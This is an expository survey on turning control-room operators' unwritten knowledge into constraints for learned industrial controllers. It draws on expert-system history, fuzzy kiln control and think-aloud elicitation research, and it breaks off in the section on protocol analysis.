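# Turning operators' unwritten expertise into constraints for learned control systems

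## Unwritten operator knowledge and the constraints placed on learned controllers

Control-room operators run power stations, electricity grids, waterworks and chemical plants. They watch instruments, adjust automatic equipment and step in when it fails. After some years at one plant, an operator knows limits and warning signs that no manual records, such as a pump that shakes at one particular speed or a sound that comes before a blockage. Engineers have begun to hand some operator decisions to learned controllers, which are programs trained on data or in simulation to choose actions, instead of following rules that an engineer wrote by hand. A learned controller reliably stays within only the limits that people have built into it, so someone has to find the unwritten limits, judge which are sound, and write those down in a form that software can enforce. The makers of expert systems, the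 rule-based AI programs of the 1980s, met an early version of this problem when they found that getting rules out of experts was the slowest part of their work.

### What operators do and what stays unwritten

*Controlling Complex Technical Systems* (Kluge, 2014) describes two layers of control in a process plant. The operator chooses a set point, such as the temperature of a blast furnace, and an automatic feedback loop supplies the energy to reach it, so the operator seldom controls the equipment moment by moment. The operator has to keep the process steady, tune it for yield and power use, avoid breakdowns, and recover from them with little loss. These aims conflict, since taking a plant off line for safety halts production and requires an expensive restart. A change may also show no visible effect for minutes, and some plants take days to start up. Control room operators see the plant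 only through its sensors, so field operators, each of whom Kluge calls a "human sensor", walk the site and check whether the readings are right.

Grid operators must keep power lines within thermal, voltage and stability limits. *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, by Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, describes how engineers think of a remedy, test it in a simulator, and try another if it fails. They can change how lines connect, shift generation between power stations, limit consumption or use batteries. An overloaded line heats up and expands until it disconnects automatically, so each remedy has a "last time to decide", which is the deadline minus the time the remedy needs to work. Engineers choose a remedy based more on experience and manual simulation than on protocol.

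Operators' unwritten knowledge takes several forms. Perceptual cues are the best known. Writing in Tech Briefs in December 2025, Sarah Cohen of AMESA, a company that sells AI control systems, says operators notice trouble from signs such as the tone of a motor and the pattern of a flame. Operators also have a sense of timing, such as how long to wait before concluding that a valve has had no effect, or when a reactor has left start-up and needs different handling. They also know the exceptions, the days when the usual procedure gives the wrong answer. In WaterWorld's *RLCore launches reinforcement learning tool for water system optimization*, Ganesh Rao, who heads the water-control firm RLCore, gives the example of an operator who knows that a football game is on and that the load will rise, information the software lacks.

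The limits most relevant to constraints are those specific to one machine. Two pumps of the same model age differently, and the manual describes neither as it is today. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) notes that manufacturers often do not supply details of how components behave, and that equipment gradually loses efficiency.

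Operators work out much of their unwritten knowledge for themselves. *There is more to monitoring a nuclear power plant* (2000), a field study at two plants, found that the hard part of monitoring was picking relevant signs out of a noisy background, and that operators had devised their own ways to make those signs stand out. Bainbridge (1983) described how operators without explicit training form hypotheses about how the process might behave and develop strategies from them. Some of these hypotheses will be wrong, which is one reason not to build everything an operator believes into a controller.

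### Tacit knowledge

The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote about tacit knowing in *Personal Knowledge* (1958) and summarized the idea in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) as "we can know more than we can tell". He gave the example of people who recognize an acquaintance's face in a crowd but cannot say which features they recognized it by. Polanyi's explanation was that a skilled person relies on many particulars while attending to the whole they make up. Similarly, an operator who thinks a turbine sounds wrong relies on the sound while attending to the turbine, and may be unable to describe the sound.

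In a less quoted part of the example, Polanyi noted that the police could recover much of what a witness knew by showing a collection of noses, mouths and other features and letting the witness choose. He thought his point still held, because the witness could not explain how they matched a remembered nose to a picture. An engineer who only needs to recover what the witness knows may not need that explanation.

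Tacit knowledge, then, is knowledge that a person uses in skilled work but has not put into words, and perhaps cannot. The "perhaps" matters a good deal. Some knowledge is unwritten because nobody asked. Cohen reports that an expert at a glass plant, doing a job that takes over a decade to master, described seven distinct control strategies once AMESA's engineers set out to collect them. Other knowledge may resist words however well the interviewer asks, and the tone of a failing motor is a plausible candidate. A gap in the manual looks the same in both cases. (An operator may also stay silent on purpose, since knowledge that nobody else has is a form of job security.)

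Polanyi's other famous example, the bicycle, suggests that engineers can sometimes work around knowledge that people can't put into words. His physical rule for staying upright is that, for a given lean, the curvature of the path must be inversely proportional to the square of the speed. No cyclist uses this rule, and learning it would not help anyone ride, but a machine could use it. A constraint has to mark where danger begins, which it can do without reproducing the operator's thought process.

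### Learned controllers and reinforcement learning

Most industrial automation consists of fixed feedback loops. The most common type uses a PID controller, which corrects a process based on the current error, the accumulated past error and how fast the error is changing. Engineers tune the controller and rarely adjust it afterward.

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. At each step the controller receives the state of the plant, chooses an action, and gets a number called the reward. Over many repetitions, training shifts its choices towards those that earn more total reward. Researchers call the resulting map from states to actions a policy. Other learned controllers copy the actions in operators' records, but reinforcement learning dominates recent work on plants.

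Lademann and colleagues describe a heating network at a research factory in Darmstadt. It has two combined heat and power units, which burn gas to make both heat and electricity, along with a boiler and a storage tank that the controller can charge or discharge. The state includes tank temperatures, heat demand, energy prices and how long each unit has been running. Every three minutes the controller picks one of three settings for each of the four devices, which gives 81 possible combinations before any restrictions. The reward subtracts the costs of gas, electricity and maintenance, plus penalties for problems such as missed temperature targets. The controller was trained in a simulator, in one-week episodes of 3,360 decisions each.

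### What a constraint is

A constraint is a condition on states or actions that the controller must satisfy whatever the reward. The usual formal version, which researchers call a constrained Markov decision process, reads:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\, c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, and $r$ is the reward. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over possible outcomes. The cost function $c$ measures harm separately from reward, and $d$ is the most harm the designers will accept.

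Suppose $c$ equals 1 whenever a tank is above 85 °C and 0 otherwise. The constraint is hard if $d=0$, because the policy may then never overheat the tank, whereas a $d$ above 0 permits some overheating as long as the average of $c$ does not exceed $d$. An operator who says "never" means $d=0$, but an engineer who reports that a controller satisfies its constraints may be referring to constraints with $d$ above 0.

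A soft constraint instead subtracts a penalty from the reward when the controller breaches a limit. The controller maximises $r-\lambda c$, where $r$ is the reward, $c$ measures the breach and $\lambda$ sets the penalty. If overheating the tank for an hour earns €8 and the penalty is €5, the best policy overheats the tank for a net gain of €3. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) makes the general point that training for expected reward gives no hard guarantee against catastrophic actions, especially in rare disturbances.

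Limits on states also differ from limits on actions, and the Darmstadt system has both. In production mode, the middle of the buffer tank must stay between 45 and 85 °C, which is a state limit. Each heat and power unit must run for at least three hours once it has started, which is an action limit, and the software enforces it by removing "off" from the options until the time is up. The action limit is easier to enforce as a hard limit because a program can check a command before sending it. Guaranteeing a state limit requires predicting how the plant's state will change. At Darmstadt, the older rule-based controller takes over when the tank temperature leaves its range, which shortens a breach but cannot prevent one. The project also used a soft limit, penalizing the controller each time it switched a device on.

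### Why an unstated limit matters more for an optimiser

A hypothetical pump vibrates badly between 1,150 and 1,250 revolutions a minute. Operators pass through this range quickly, but nobody has written that down. A trainee will probably do no harm, because trainees copy the previous shift's settings, try few new ones, and ask about the noise when they hear it. If a controller is trained in a simulator that leaves out vibration, and 1,200 revolutions a minute is the cheapest speed by a cent, training will tend to settle there and the pump will run at that speed for weeks. The damage appears in neither $r$ nor $c$, so training does not penalize it.

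Alarms, and the interlocks that automatically shut equipment down, might not help because they cover only the hazards that designers foresaw and wrote down. A pump can vibrate until it breaks while every reading stays within its alarm settings.

The Darmstadt results show a mild version of the effect. Over 90 simulated days, the heat and power units ran for an average of 15.6 hours at a time under the rule-based controller and 4.4 under the learned one, against the manufacturer's written minimum average of three. Longer runs are better for the machine, but only that minimum and some penalties protected against short ones, and the learned controller gave up most of the margin the old rules had left above the minimum. In three days on the real plant the gap nearly vanished, at 11.2 hours against 10.8, so the results are evidence about optimisation in a simulator, not about engine wear.

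Unforeseen actions can also be good ones. ENEOS Materials, a Japanese maker of synthetic rubber, put a learned controller in charge of two valves on a distillation column. Yokogawa, which supplied the software, reports in *"A world's first" is now routine* that during the first 35 days operators rang a manager to ask whether they could stop the controller, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. The movements were harmless, and staff say they have learned from them. If the engineers had turned every operator habit into a constraint, they would have ruled out these movements. Lademann and colleagues note that building expert knowledge into the list of permitted actions can speed up learning but can also exclude the best solution.

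### Where learned controllers now stand

The ENEOS column is the clearest case of routine deployment. Operators used to adjust its two valves about every 15 minutes. Yokogawa (2023) announced the controller's formal adoption after a field test of almost a year. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* reports that the controller has run for more than four years and uses about 40 per cent less steam than manual control did. Engineers first trained it in a simulator, and operators then entered its recommendations by hand for six months. It still runs inside rule-based limits, with the old alarms and interlocks active. Yokogawa sponsored the Control Global coverage, so all of this evidence comes from the supplier and its customer. At the glass plant, the senior operator certified AMESA's system for automatic control, but the company chose to use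 it only for advice.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes live cooling trials from 2022 that saved 9 per cent of energy at a university campus and 13 per cent at a commercial building. In those trials, the learned program recommended set points and handed control back when it had no safe action. The survey does not count Google's well-known 40 per cent cut in cooling energy as confirmed reinforcement learning, so that figure is weaker evidence than it appears. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites savings of 14 to 21 per cent from a controller trained on logged data and deployed in a production data centre. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) describes such control of production-scale data centres as still in its early stages, and *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) finds that evidence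 from deployment lags behind the algorithms.

Learned controllers for water systems are sold commercially, but there is little public evidence from working plants. RLCore launched a tool for chemical dosing, pumping and aeration in 2026, but the savings of 15 to 20 per cent that Rao quotes for one customer come from a simulation. Amii's *ISL Adapt* describes a trial on a pilot treatment plant that sent its water to the sewer so that experiments could not affect the town's supply. Other work remains in simulation. A 2025 desalination study, reported by Smart Water Magazine, used a numerical model calibrated with plant data, and *Gym4ReaL* (2025) tests a learned pump controller on a simulated town network.

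Power is the most cautious of the four. Mussi and colleagues note that reinforcement learning struggles with large networks, and *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* describes its deployment in real power systems as limited. In *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*, Khan (2026) wrote for PJM, a large American grid operator, that it was not talking about autonomous operation and that operators' discretion mattered more than ever. Smaller systems have gone further. Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026) describes a July trial in which a reinforcement-learning model helped to make small power adjustments at a low-power reactor at Purdue University, while the reactor's own safety systems retained final authority. The Darmstadt controller also ran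 on real equipment, for three days. In simulation, it had cut operating costs from 8.8 to 7.2 cents per kilowatt-hour. On the real network, it cost 8.6 cents and fell short of the target temperature by 3.5 degrees, compared with 8.3 cents and 1.1 degrees under the old rules, though the two runs began from different conditions.

Electronic Design's *"Reinforcement Learning" Fuels the Rise of Adaptive Controllers* (2026) explains that learned programs rarely control equipment directly in safety-critical plants. Most engineers either let the program adjust a conventional controller or add a shield, a separate program that checks each proposed action against only the constraints people have supplied and replaces any action that breaks one.

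### Four views on finding the missing limits

Specialists in knowledge elicitation, many of them psychologists and human-factors engineers, believe operators could explain far more of what they know if interviewers used better methods, and AMESA builds its products partly on structured interviews. Machine-learning researchers who study imitation and inverse constraint learning would infer a controller's limits from operators' behaviour, looking for profitable options that skilled operators never take. Process-safety engineers, along with cognitive engineers in the tradition of Jens Rasmussen and Kim Vicente, would derive the limits from the plant's physics, its equipment and the ways it can fail. Researchers in interactive machine learning would let operators correct the controller while it is in use, and Mussi and colleagues describe a grid assistant that would learn continuously from operator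 feedback.

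## Why expert systems struggled to acquire knowledge

An expert system has two main parts. The rule base holds knowledge of one subject, mostly as if-then statements. The inference engine is a general program that finds the rules that apply to a case and draws conclusions from them. Engineers could reuse an inference engine for a new subject, but they had to collect new rules, so the cost of a new system depended largely on how fast they could get them from experts.

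### Rules, inference engines and interviews

Researchers at Stanford built MYCIN in the 1970s to diagnose bacterial infections and recommend drugs. One of its rules, in plain English, was: if the organism stains Gram-negative, is rod-shaped and grows without oxygen, there is suggestive evidence (0.6) that it is *Bacteroides*. The 0.6 is a certainty factor, the experts' estimate of how strongly the conditions support the conclusion, on a scale where 1 means certain.

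The inference engine worked backwards. To identify an organism, it found the rules that named one in their conclusions, then tried to establish their conditions by using other rules or asking the doctor. When two rules supported the same conclusion with certainties $a$ and $b$, the engine combined them as $a+b(1-a)$. Another rule gave 0.7 for *Bacteroides* when a bloodstream infection had probably started from the gut and the sample came from a normally sterile site. If both rules applied in full, the combined certainty was $0.6+0.7\times0.4=0.88$. Neither rule referred to the other, so builders hoped to improve a system by adding one rule at a time.

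A knowledge engineer, usually a programmer who didn't know the subject, got the rules by interviewing experts. *Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986) describes how to do this well. The engineer collects five to ten test cases and watches one expert solve some of them, which reveals more of the real method than the expert's description would. The engineer then writes down the apparent procedure and follows it literally on a case while the expert points out missing steps. Other experts try the same cases, which shows how many of the first expert's habits are personal. The team then writes a prototype that it expects to throw away.

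Edward Feigenbaum, who led much of the Stanford work, called knowledge acquisition the critical bottleneck in artificial intelligence. He argued that an expert system's performance depended more on how much subject knowledge it contained than on clever inference. Progress was therefore limited by how fast engineers could get knowledge from experts and encode it by hand.

### What the projects of the 1980s recorded

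The best-known commercial expert system was XCON, originally called R1. Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used it to check orders for its VAX computers, add missing parts and lay out the 90 or so components. The prototype that DEC tested in early 1980 had about 750 rules. By 1986 XCON had about 3,500, and expanding the prototype had taken over 50 person-years. Bobrow and colleagues count 2,500 added rules, or about one per person-week. That figure includes programming, testing and rewriting, so it overstates the time spent with experts, but it is a fair guide to how much work DEC put into each working rule.

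Experts often disagreed, and system developers sometimes discovered this late. The oil-services company Schlumberger built the Dipmeter Advisor, a program that interpreted measurements of how rock layers tilt around a borehole. Its developers based the first rules on one expert and learned only late in the project that several others worked in a very different style. At Xerox, the engineers who designed paper paths for copiers turned out to specialise in different parts of the job, and some who produced plausible designs could not analyse whether those designs would work.

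A single expert can also hold rules that conflict. Experts may not notice a contradiction until both rules apply to the same case, according to D'Agapeyeff's *The nature of expertise and its elicitation for business expert systems*, which draws on experience at Expertech, a British company that sold expert-system software. Experts then settle it by adding a special case or a rule about which one takes priority. But different experts could sometimes agree. When Expertech brought 18 family doctors together for a weekend to record how they diagnosed four routine conditions, the doctors were able to agree on draft rules, though these were far from complete.

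Expert systems were also brittle: they could fail badly on cases slightly outside the ones their builders had in mind. In 1984, the computer scientist John McCarthy gave the example of a patient with cholera, for whom MYCIN would recommend two weeks of an antibiotic and nothing else. The drug would kill the bacteria, but the patient would die of dehydration long before the course ended. MYCIN linked symptoms to diseases and diseases to drugs without any model of the body. As Bobrow and colleagues explain, experts use shortcuts in common cases and reason from fundamentals in unusual ones, so a rule base that holds only the shortcuts is missing the fundamentals. The rules also often omitted the conditions under which they stopped being valid.

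More interviewing did not easily fix this. Engineers learned from worked cases, and they could not collect many examples of a problem that came up once every six months. Bobrow and colleagues concluded that expert systems suited fairly routine tasks. XCON's work fits that description, since it configured over 97 per cent of VAX-11 orders.

After the system went into use, DEC made particular people responsible for correcting the parts database, the rules and the input data, and the cost of upkeep stayed high. Roughly half of the 2,500 added rules repaired or refined what the prototype already did, with just under 40 per cent of the total making major refinements and 10 per cent making minor ones. The rest came from changes in what DEC sold or wanted. About 35 per cent of the total covered new types of computer, and 15 per cent extended the job to tasks such as laying out cables.

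### Competing explanations

Poor interviewing is the most hopeful explanation, because engineers can fix it. D'Agapeyeff doubts that unprompted interviews are a good way to get rules, but thinks experts have plenty to say when something jogs their memory. Expertech's engineers wrote a few rules, ran them in front of the expert, and used the program's mistakes as prompts. When a new combination of facts produced a wrong answer, experts would state a rule involving factors the engineer had never heard of. D'Agapeyeff also recalls a project in which nobody mentioned "blue widgets", a whole class of item, until the last stages.

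The evidence for this view is broad but weak. D'Agapeyeff draws on about 2,000 knowledge bases, including a Finnish bank's loan adviser with about 3,000 rules, but admits that the evidence of success is mainly anecdotal. Expertech also had software to sell. Experiments that measure how much knowledge different interview methods yield are a better test, and a later section covers them.

In *Mind over Machine* (1986), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, raised a more basic objection. They argued that beginners follow rules but experts mostly do not. With enough experience, a person recognises a situation as similar to earlier ones and sees what to do. An expert who has to supply rules goes back to thinking like a beginner and gives the rules beginners learn, so a program built from them may become competent but will not match the expert. D'Agapeyeff is far more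 optimistic about interviews, but agrees that experts seem to match situations to actions instead of searching through possibilities.

If the Dreyfus brothers were right, expert systems should have done worst at tasks that depend on recognition and best at tasks that consist of rules. XCON's success is consistent with that, since specifications determine whether a part fits in a cabinet. However, their objection concerns how experts think, and a program can sometimes get the same result by other means. XCON could fill in orders correctly whether or not DEC's clerks followed the same rules in their heads.

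William Clancey, who had worked on MYCIN, came to reject the idea that experts have rules in their heads that an interviewer can extract. Gaines (2000), in *Knowledge Science and Technology*, summarises Clancey's later position as the view that people generate their behaviour and their explanations of it on the spot, rather than applying stored scripts. Kenneth Ford and colleagues argued in 1993 that the expert and the engineer construct a model together during the interview. On this view, the resulting rules are new and may work well or badly, and the expert's agreement with them does not prove that they describe what the expert does.

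Work on Pride, Xerox's program for designing paper paths, looks a lot like joint construction. Before writing any code, the engineers and experts produced a document of over 20 pages, with more than 100 pages of appendices. They circulated it for correction, and the engineers then tried to solve new design problems by following it exactly, which exposed steps the experts had been taking without mentioning. Bobrow and colleagues wrote that "Knowledge is an artifact, worthy of design." D'Agapeyeff preferred to call elicitation a journey of discovery, but Expertech's cycle of drafting, running and correcting was much the same as the work on Pride. In practice, engineers need to test the rules on cases, however confident the expert sounds.

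Others attribute the decline of expert systems to cost. In the Computer History Museum's *AI* (2018), a transcript of a meeting of industry pioneers, Fritz Kunze of the software company Franz recalled that other companies were trying to sell software for specialised computers that cost $100,000, which was too much for the market. Most of those companies did not survive. In 1985, expert-system sales were forecast to grow elevenfold by 1990, but Gaines finds that this boom did not seem to happen, although ordinary business software absorbed many of the techniques.

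Good rules could also become useless when circumstances changed. Xerox spent three months on a program to diagnose faults in a troublesome disk unit, then paused the work for another three. By the time work resumed, the company had replaced the unit with one that had a single, easily swapped circuit board, so it no longer needed the rules.

Elicitation problems are hard to separate from economic ones, because slow elicitation costs money. *Knowledge Acquisition*, a page on the computer scientist Tom Gruber's website, gives the bottleneck as the main reason that expert systems did not spread, but adds that databases were far easier to build and maintain. XCON was expensive to build and maintain, yet Bobrow and colleagues had heard that by 1986 it repaid its development cost every few months. The bottleneck limited expert systems to problems valuable enough to justify years of work and stable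 enough for the rules to stay useful.

### Fuzzy control from operators' rules

Control engineers had more success with operators' rules. In the early 1970s, Ebrahim Mamdani and Seto Assilian at Queen Mary College in London tried to make a controller learn to run a small steam engine. Starting from nothing, it failed to learn before the engine ran out of water. The project also trained controllers on a human operator's actions, an early form of behavioural cloning. The researchers then started the controller with rules that an operator had stated in words. In *An Experiment in Linguistic Synthesis with a Fuzzy Logic Controller*, a reprint of their 1975 paper, Mamdani and Assilian (1999) report that these rules worked "far better than expected" without any learning.

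Their method relied on fuzzy logic, which Lotfi Zadeh had introduced in 1965. Fuzzy logic allows a statement to be partly true, so a pressure can be "slightly low" to a degree of 0.8. A paper by King and Mamdani in *Discrete Systems and Fuzzy Reasoning* (Mamdani and Gaines, 1976) lists the rules: 15 that adjusted the boiler's heat according to its pressure, and nine that adjusted the throttle according to the engine's speed. Every ten seconds the controller measured how far the pressure and speed were from their targets and how those errors had changed, and expressed these measurements on a stepped scale.

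One rule was to increase the heat by a medium amount if the pressure was slightly low and was either steady or drifting slightly further from its target. Suppose the pressure is two steps below target and has moved one step further away since the last reading. In King and Mamdani's table, two steps below target counts as "slightly low" to degree 1.0. If the same table also applies to changes, a movement of one step counts as a slight drift to degree 0.8. Fuzzy logic takes the smaller value for "and", so the rule applies with strength 0.8.

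A "medium" increase in heat is also a range of values with different degrees, and the controller caps those degrees at the strength of the rule:

| Increase in heat, in steps | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree to which it is "medium" | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| After capping at 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

The controller does this for every rule and keeps the highest degree that any rule gives to each possible action:

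$$\mu(h)=\max_i\ \min\big(A_i(e),\,B_i(\Delta e),\,C_i(h)\big)$$

Here $e$ is the error, $\Delta e$ is its change and $h$ is a possible change in heat. For rule $i$, $A_i$ and $B_i$ are the degrees to which its two conditions hold, and $C_i$ is the degree to which $h$ fits its recommendation. The controller applies the $h$ with the highest $\mu$. If several neighbouring values tie, it takes the middle one. In this example no other rule has a strength above 0.1, so the controller increases the heat by four steps.

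The engineers also used the curve of $\mu$ to check what the operator had told them. Two peaks meant that two rules contradicted each other, and a curve with no strong peak meant that no good rule covered the situation. The fuzzy controller gave good control at all operating points, whereas a conventional digital controller needed different settings at different points.

Cement makers soon took up the idea. A cement kiln is a long rotating furnace, and engineers had found it very hard to model. The patent *Method of controlling a rotary kiln during start-up* describes early attempts at control with mathematical models as disappointing and reports that none became a commercial product. L. P. Holmblad and J.-J. Østergaard, at the Danish kiln maker F. L. Smidth, instead combined Mamdani's method with the instructions kiln operators already used. *Intelligent control system of an industrial lime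 kiln process* dates the first fuzzy trials on a cement kiln to 1978.

Others followed with their own mixtures. Skjøth (1984) describes a controller at an Oregon cement plant that combined verbal rules with relationships estimated statistically from process data. It made the kiln steadier and its control less dependent on each operator's approach. *ABB‐LINKMAN CLASSIC CONTROLS CEMENT KILN LIKE AN EXPERT* (Haspel, 1992), an article on a commercial rule-based system that began at the British cement company Blue Circle, reports that the system was running in 42 plants by 1992.

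### Why process control went better

These controllers used few measurements. The steam-engine rules needed only an error and its change for each of the two loops. A 1972 handbook by Peray and Waddell gave 27 rules for a kiln, based on two temperatures and the oxygen in the exhaust gas. Each reading could be low, acceptable or high, which gives $3^3=27$ combinations, so the rules could cover all of them. Kiln operators may watch up to 20 variables, but three were enough for a usable controller.

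The handbook also meant that much of the elicitation was already done. Some of its content was far from obvious. When both temperatures and the oxygen are low, the operator should increase the fuel and the fan speed if the burning zone is only slightly too cold, but cut the fuel and slow the kiln down if it is drastically too cold. An engineer working from common sense could easily get the second instruction backwards.

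The steam-engine rules contained much less special knowledge. In another paper in the 1976 collection, Mamdani, Procyk and Baaklini report that many later projects reused the pressure rules on other plants with only minor changes. They explain that the rules describe a relationship found in most plants, where more input produces more output. King and Mamdani say the original rules came from technical knowledge of the engine as well as operating experience. A control engineer could probably have written similar rules without an operator. The experiment therefore shows that verbal rules can run a machine, but it provides little evidence about whether interviews can capture rare expertise.

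It also helped that a kiln changes slowly enough for an operator to make decisions minutes apart and explain them in words. Each decision is a small correction, and if it is slightly wrong, the controller can correct it after the next measurement. MYCIN could not correct its advice once a doctor had acted on it.

Slowness does cause trouble when it is a delay before the process responds. King and Mamdani tried the pressure rules on a heated tank whose temperature took about a minute to respond. The temperature kept swinging around the target, but control became good again when they removed the delay from their simulation. The rules used only the current error and its change, so they did not account for heat that had been added but had not yet changed the measured temperature. A patient operator would wait for that heat to take effect, but short if-then rules tend to leave out this kind of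 timing knowledge.

Finally, engineers could tune a controller on the plant. In 1975 British Steel tested a fuzzy controller that added water to the raw material for a sinter plant, which bakes iron ore into lumps for the blast furnace. In the first trial, it cut the variation in how easily air passed through the material by 40 per cent compared with manual control. The existing conventional controller typically achieved 33 per cent. Later the fuzzy controller achieved only 23 per cent, until the engineers halved the size of its actions, which raised the figure to 38 per cent. When they doubled the size instead, it did slightly worse than manual control. The verbal rules stayed the same throughout, so they did not determine on their own how well the controller worked. *Fuzzy Logic in Control Systems* (1990) notes that engineers still had no systematic procedure for designing a fuzzy controller.

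By contrast, engineers at a fermentation plant run by the drug company Eli Lilly avoided much of the difficulty of unusual cases by leaving them to people. In their account, which Gaines quotes, an expert system took over an experienced employee's routine checks and saved him 40 hours a month. The system paged him or an assistant whenever it found a problem or its result was uncertain.

### Which difficulties carry over to constraints

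A constraint only has to state what a controller must not do, so its author can leave out most of the knowledge that made XCON so large. Pride contained constraints of this sort, such as a rule that one roller must be at least 1.2 times as wide as its partner. Engineers ran their own designs through these checks, and in one test Pride found flaws they had missed. The checks were useful even though everyone knew they were incomplete, because an engineer was still in charge of the design. A learned controller has no engineer's judgement to make up for missing constraints, so completeness matters more than it did for Pride.

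Operators may also find limits easier to state than methods. Mamdani, Procyk and Baaklini observed that people who could not explain how they controlled a plant could often describe the result they wanted. They built a program that changed the control rules whenever the plant's output left a specified band. When the program started with no control rules, it arrived at a set that performed marginally better than the one it developed from an experienced operator's rules. This weakens the Dreyfus objection, since the operator supplied the boundary without having to explain the skill. But the band applied to a quantity that an instrument already measured. If the operator recognises danger by a sound or a pattern across several displays, someone must first find a measurement that identifies the same condition.

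Rare cases are a bigger problem for learned control systems than they were for expert systems. Expert-system builders could choose routine tasks and decline the others. Many of the most important constraints on learned control systems, however, concern events that an operator has seen once or twice, so there may be no test cases for them.

Exact numbers are also harder to get. British Steel could find the right size of action by trying several, but running a pump until it breaks is not a practical way to find its limit. Operators' own figures may be approximate. D'Agapeyeff describes a bank whose rule allowed simpler paperwork for estates worth less than £5,000, and notes that an expert would have treated a £5,200 estate the same way. A shield needs an exact threshold, so it will block an action just above that threshold even when the operator would have allowed it.

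A short list of constraints should be easier to maintain than 3,500 rules, but only if it includes the reason for each constraint. MYCIN had a rule against giving the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. Clancey pointed out that the rule didn't include the reason, which is that the drug stains growing teeth. A doctor who knows this may still prescribe tetracycline if the child's life is at risk. Likewise, an engineer who finds a ban on running a pump at 1,200 revolutions a minute needs to know that the old pump vibrated at that speed. Otherwise, the ban may remain in force for years after a new pump has made it unnecessary.

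## Asking operators to think aloud and to compare situations

Specialists in knowledge elicitation think the knowledge engineers of the 1980s got incomplete rules largely because they asked poor questions. An operator asked "What rules do you follow?" has to invent a general theory of their work on the spot. Protocol analysis and the repertory grid both avoid that question. In protocol analysis, operators say what they are thinking while they do a task, and a researcher works out their method from the transcript. To make a repertory grid, operators compare particular situations, and the comparisons show which distinctions they use.

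### When people can report their own thinking

For much of the twentieth century, experimental psychologists distrusted what people said about how they think. *Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980) argued that some of these reports are good evidence, and that a simple model of memory explains which ones. Short-term memory holds the few items a person is attending to, perhaps four at once. People can report an item while it is there, and can sometimes recall it later, but they cannot remember what they never attended to. Someone who multiplies 17 by 45 in their head can report the carried 3 and the intermediate product 315, because they had to hold on to both. When they add 3 and 4, the answer comes straight from long-term memory, so they can report only the 7.

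Ericsson and Simon sort verbal reports into three levels. At Level 1, people speak thoughts that were already in words. At Level 2, they put other thoughts, such as images, into words, which takes a little time but should not change the thinking. At Level 3, they select thoughts or produce new ones to meet a request, such as naming every traffic hazard while driving or giving a reason for each action. Level 3 makes people attend to things they would otherwise ignore, so it can change how they do the task.

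A researcher who wants trustworthy reports should therefore record people as they work and ask them to voice their thoughts without explaining them. Questions that have to wait should come straight after the task and concern one particular occasion. Ericsson and Simon are much more doubtful about general questions, such as "How did you do these tasks?", because people may answer from common knowledge of how the task ought to go. They also give more weight to unprompted remarks. An operator who mentions unprompted that she was trying to steady the pressure first gives better evidence of that aim than one who agrees when an interviewer suggests it.

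Pressing people for an answer can produce a false one. In an experiment by Rommetveit and Kvale, a boy learned to tell from patterns whether he would win on a wheel of fortune. He said he did not know how the winning and losing patterns differed, but when the experimenters pressed him, he gave a description that did not fit the patterns. An interviewer who presses an operator to state a limit could likewise get a false one.

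Even good reports have gaps. With practice, people stop holding the intermediate steps of a task in short-term memory. Ericsson and Simon compare this to compiling a computer program, which makes it run faster but hides its intermediate results. (A later section covers experiments in which people learned to run a simulated sugar factory but could not explain how.) People also say less, or fall silent, when a task becomes demanding. The psychologist Karl Duncker concluded in 1945 that a protocol is fairly reliable for what it contains, but not for what it leaves out. An operator's never mentioning a warning sign is therefore poor evidence that they don't use it.

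In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson had judged people's explanations of their own behaviour much more harshly, after reviewing experiments in which people identified the causes of their behaviour no more accurately than observers did. Ericsson and Simon replied that in most of these experiments the researchers had questioned people poorly. Some asked people why they had behaved differently from another group, which nobody could know from memory, and many asked too late. When people stated their rule as they worked, their words and actions matched closely. In a card-sorting experiment by Dulany and O'Connell, people put the card somewhere other than where they had said they would on only 11 of 34,408 trials. However, those people were still working out the rule, so it was fresh in their minds, whereas an operator with 20 years' practice may follow a rule without thinking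 about it any more.

In later tests, thinking aloud produced better reports than recollection but also affected how people performed the tasks. *The validity of verbal protocols* (Russo, Johnson and Stephens, 1989) compared the methods on four tasks. Thinking aloud generally slowed people down and changed their accuracy on two of the tasks, simple addition and choosing between gambles. Reports given afterwards contained substantial forgetting or fabrication on all four. *A comparison of concurrent and retrospective verbal protocol analysis* (2000) also found that thinking aloud produced more material and showed more of the steps in a decision than recollection did.

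Ericsson and Simon (1998) nevertheless maintained in *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life* that people who merely voice their thoughts go through the same sequence of thoughts as people who work in silence, and cited about 30 newer studies. The dispute matters less to an engineer looking for constraints than to a psychologist, because the engineer mainly needs to know which signs an operator looks at and what the operator expects to happen next. A small change in the operator's accuracy would not hide either.

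### From a recording to a model of the operator's method

Most people expect to explain themselves when someone is listening, so Ericsson and Simon recommend practice on a simple problem first, such as multiplying 24 by 36. Someone thinking aloud properly says fragments like "carry the 2" and "one forty four", without turning them into sentences for the listener.

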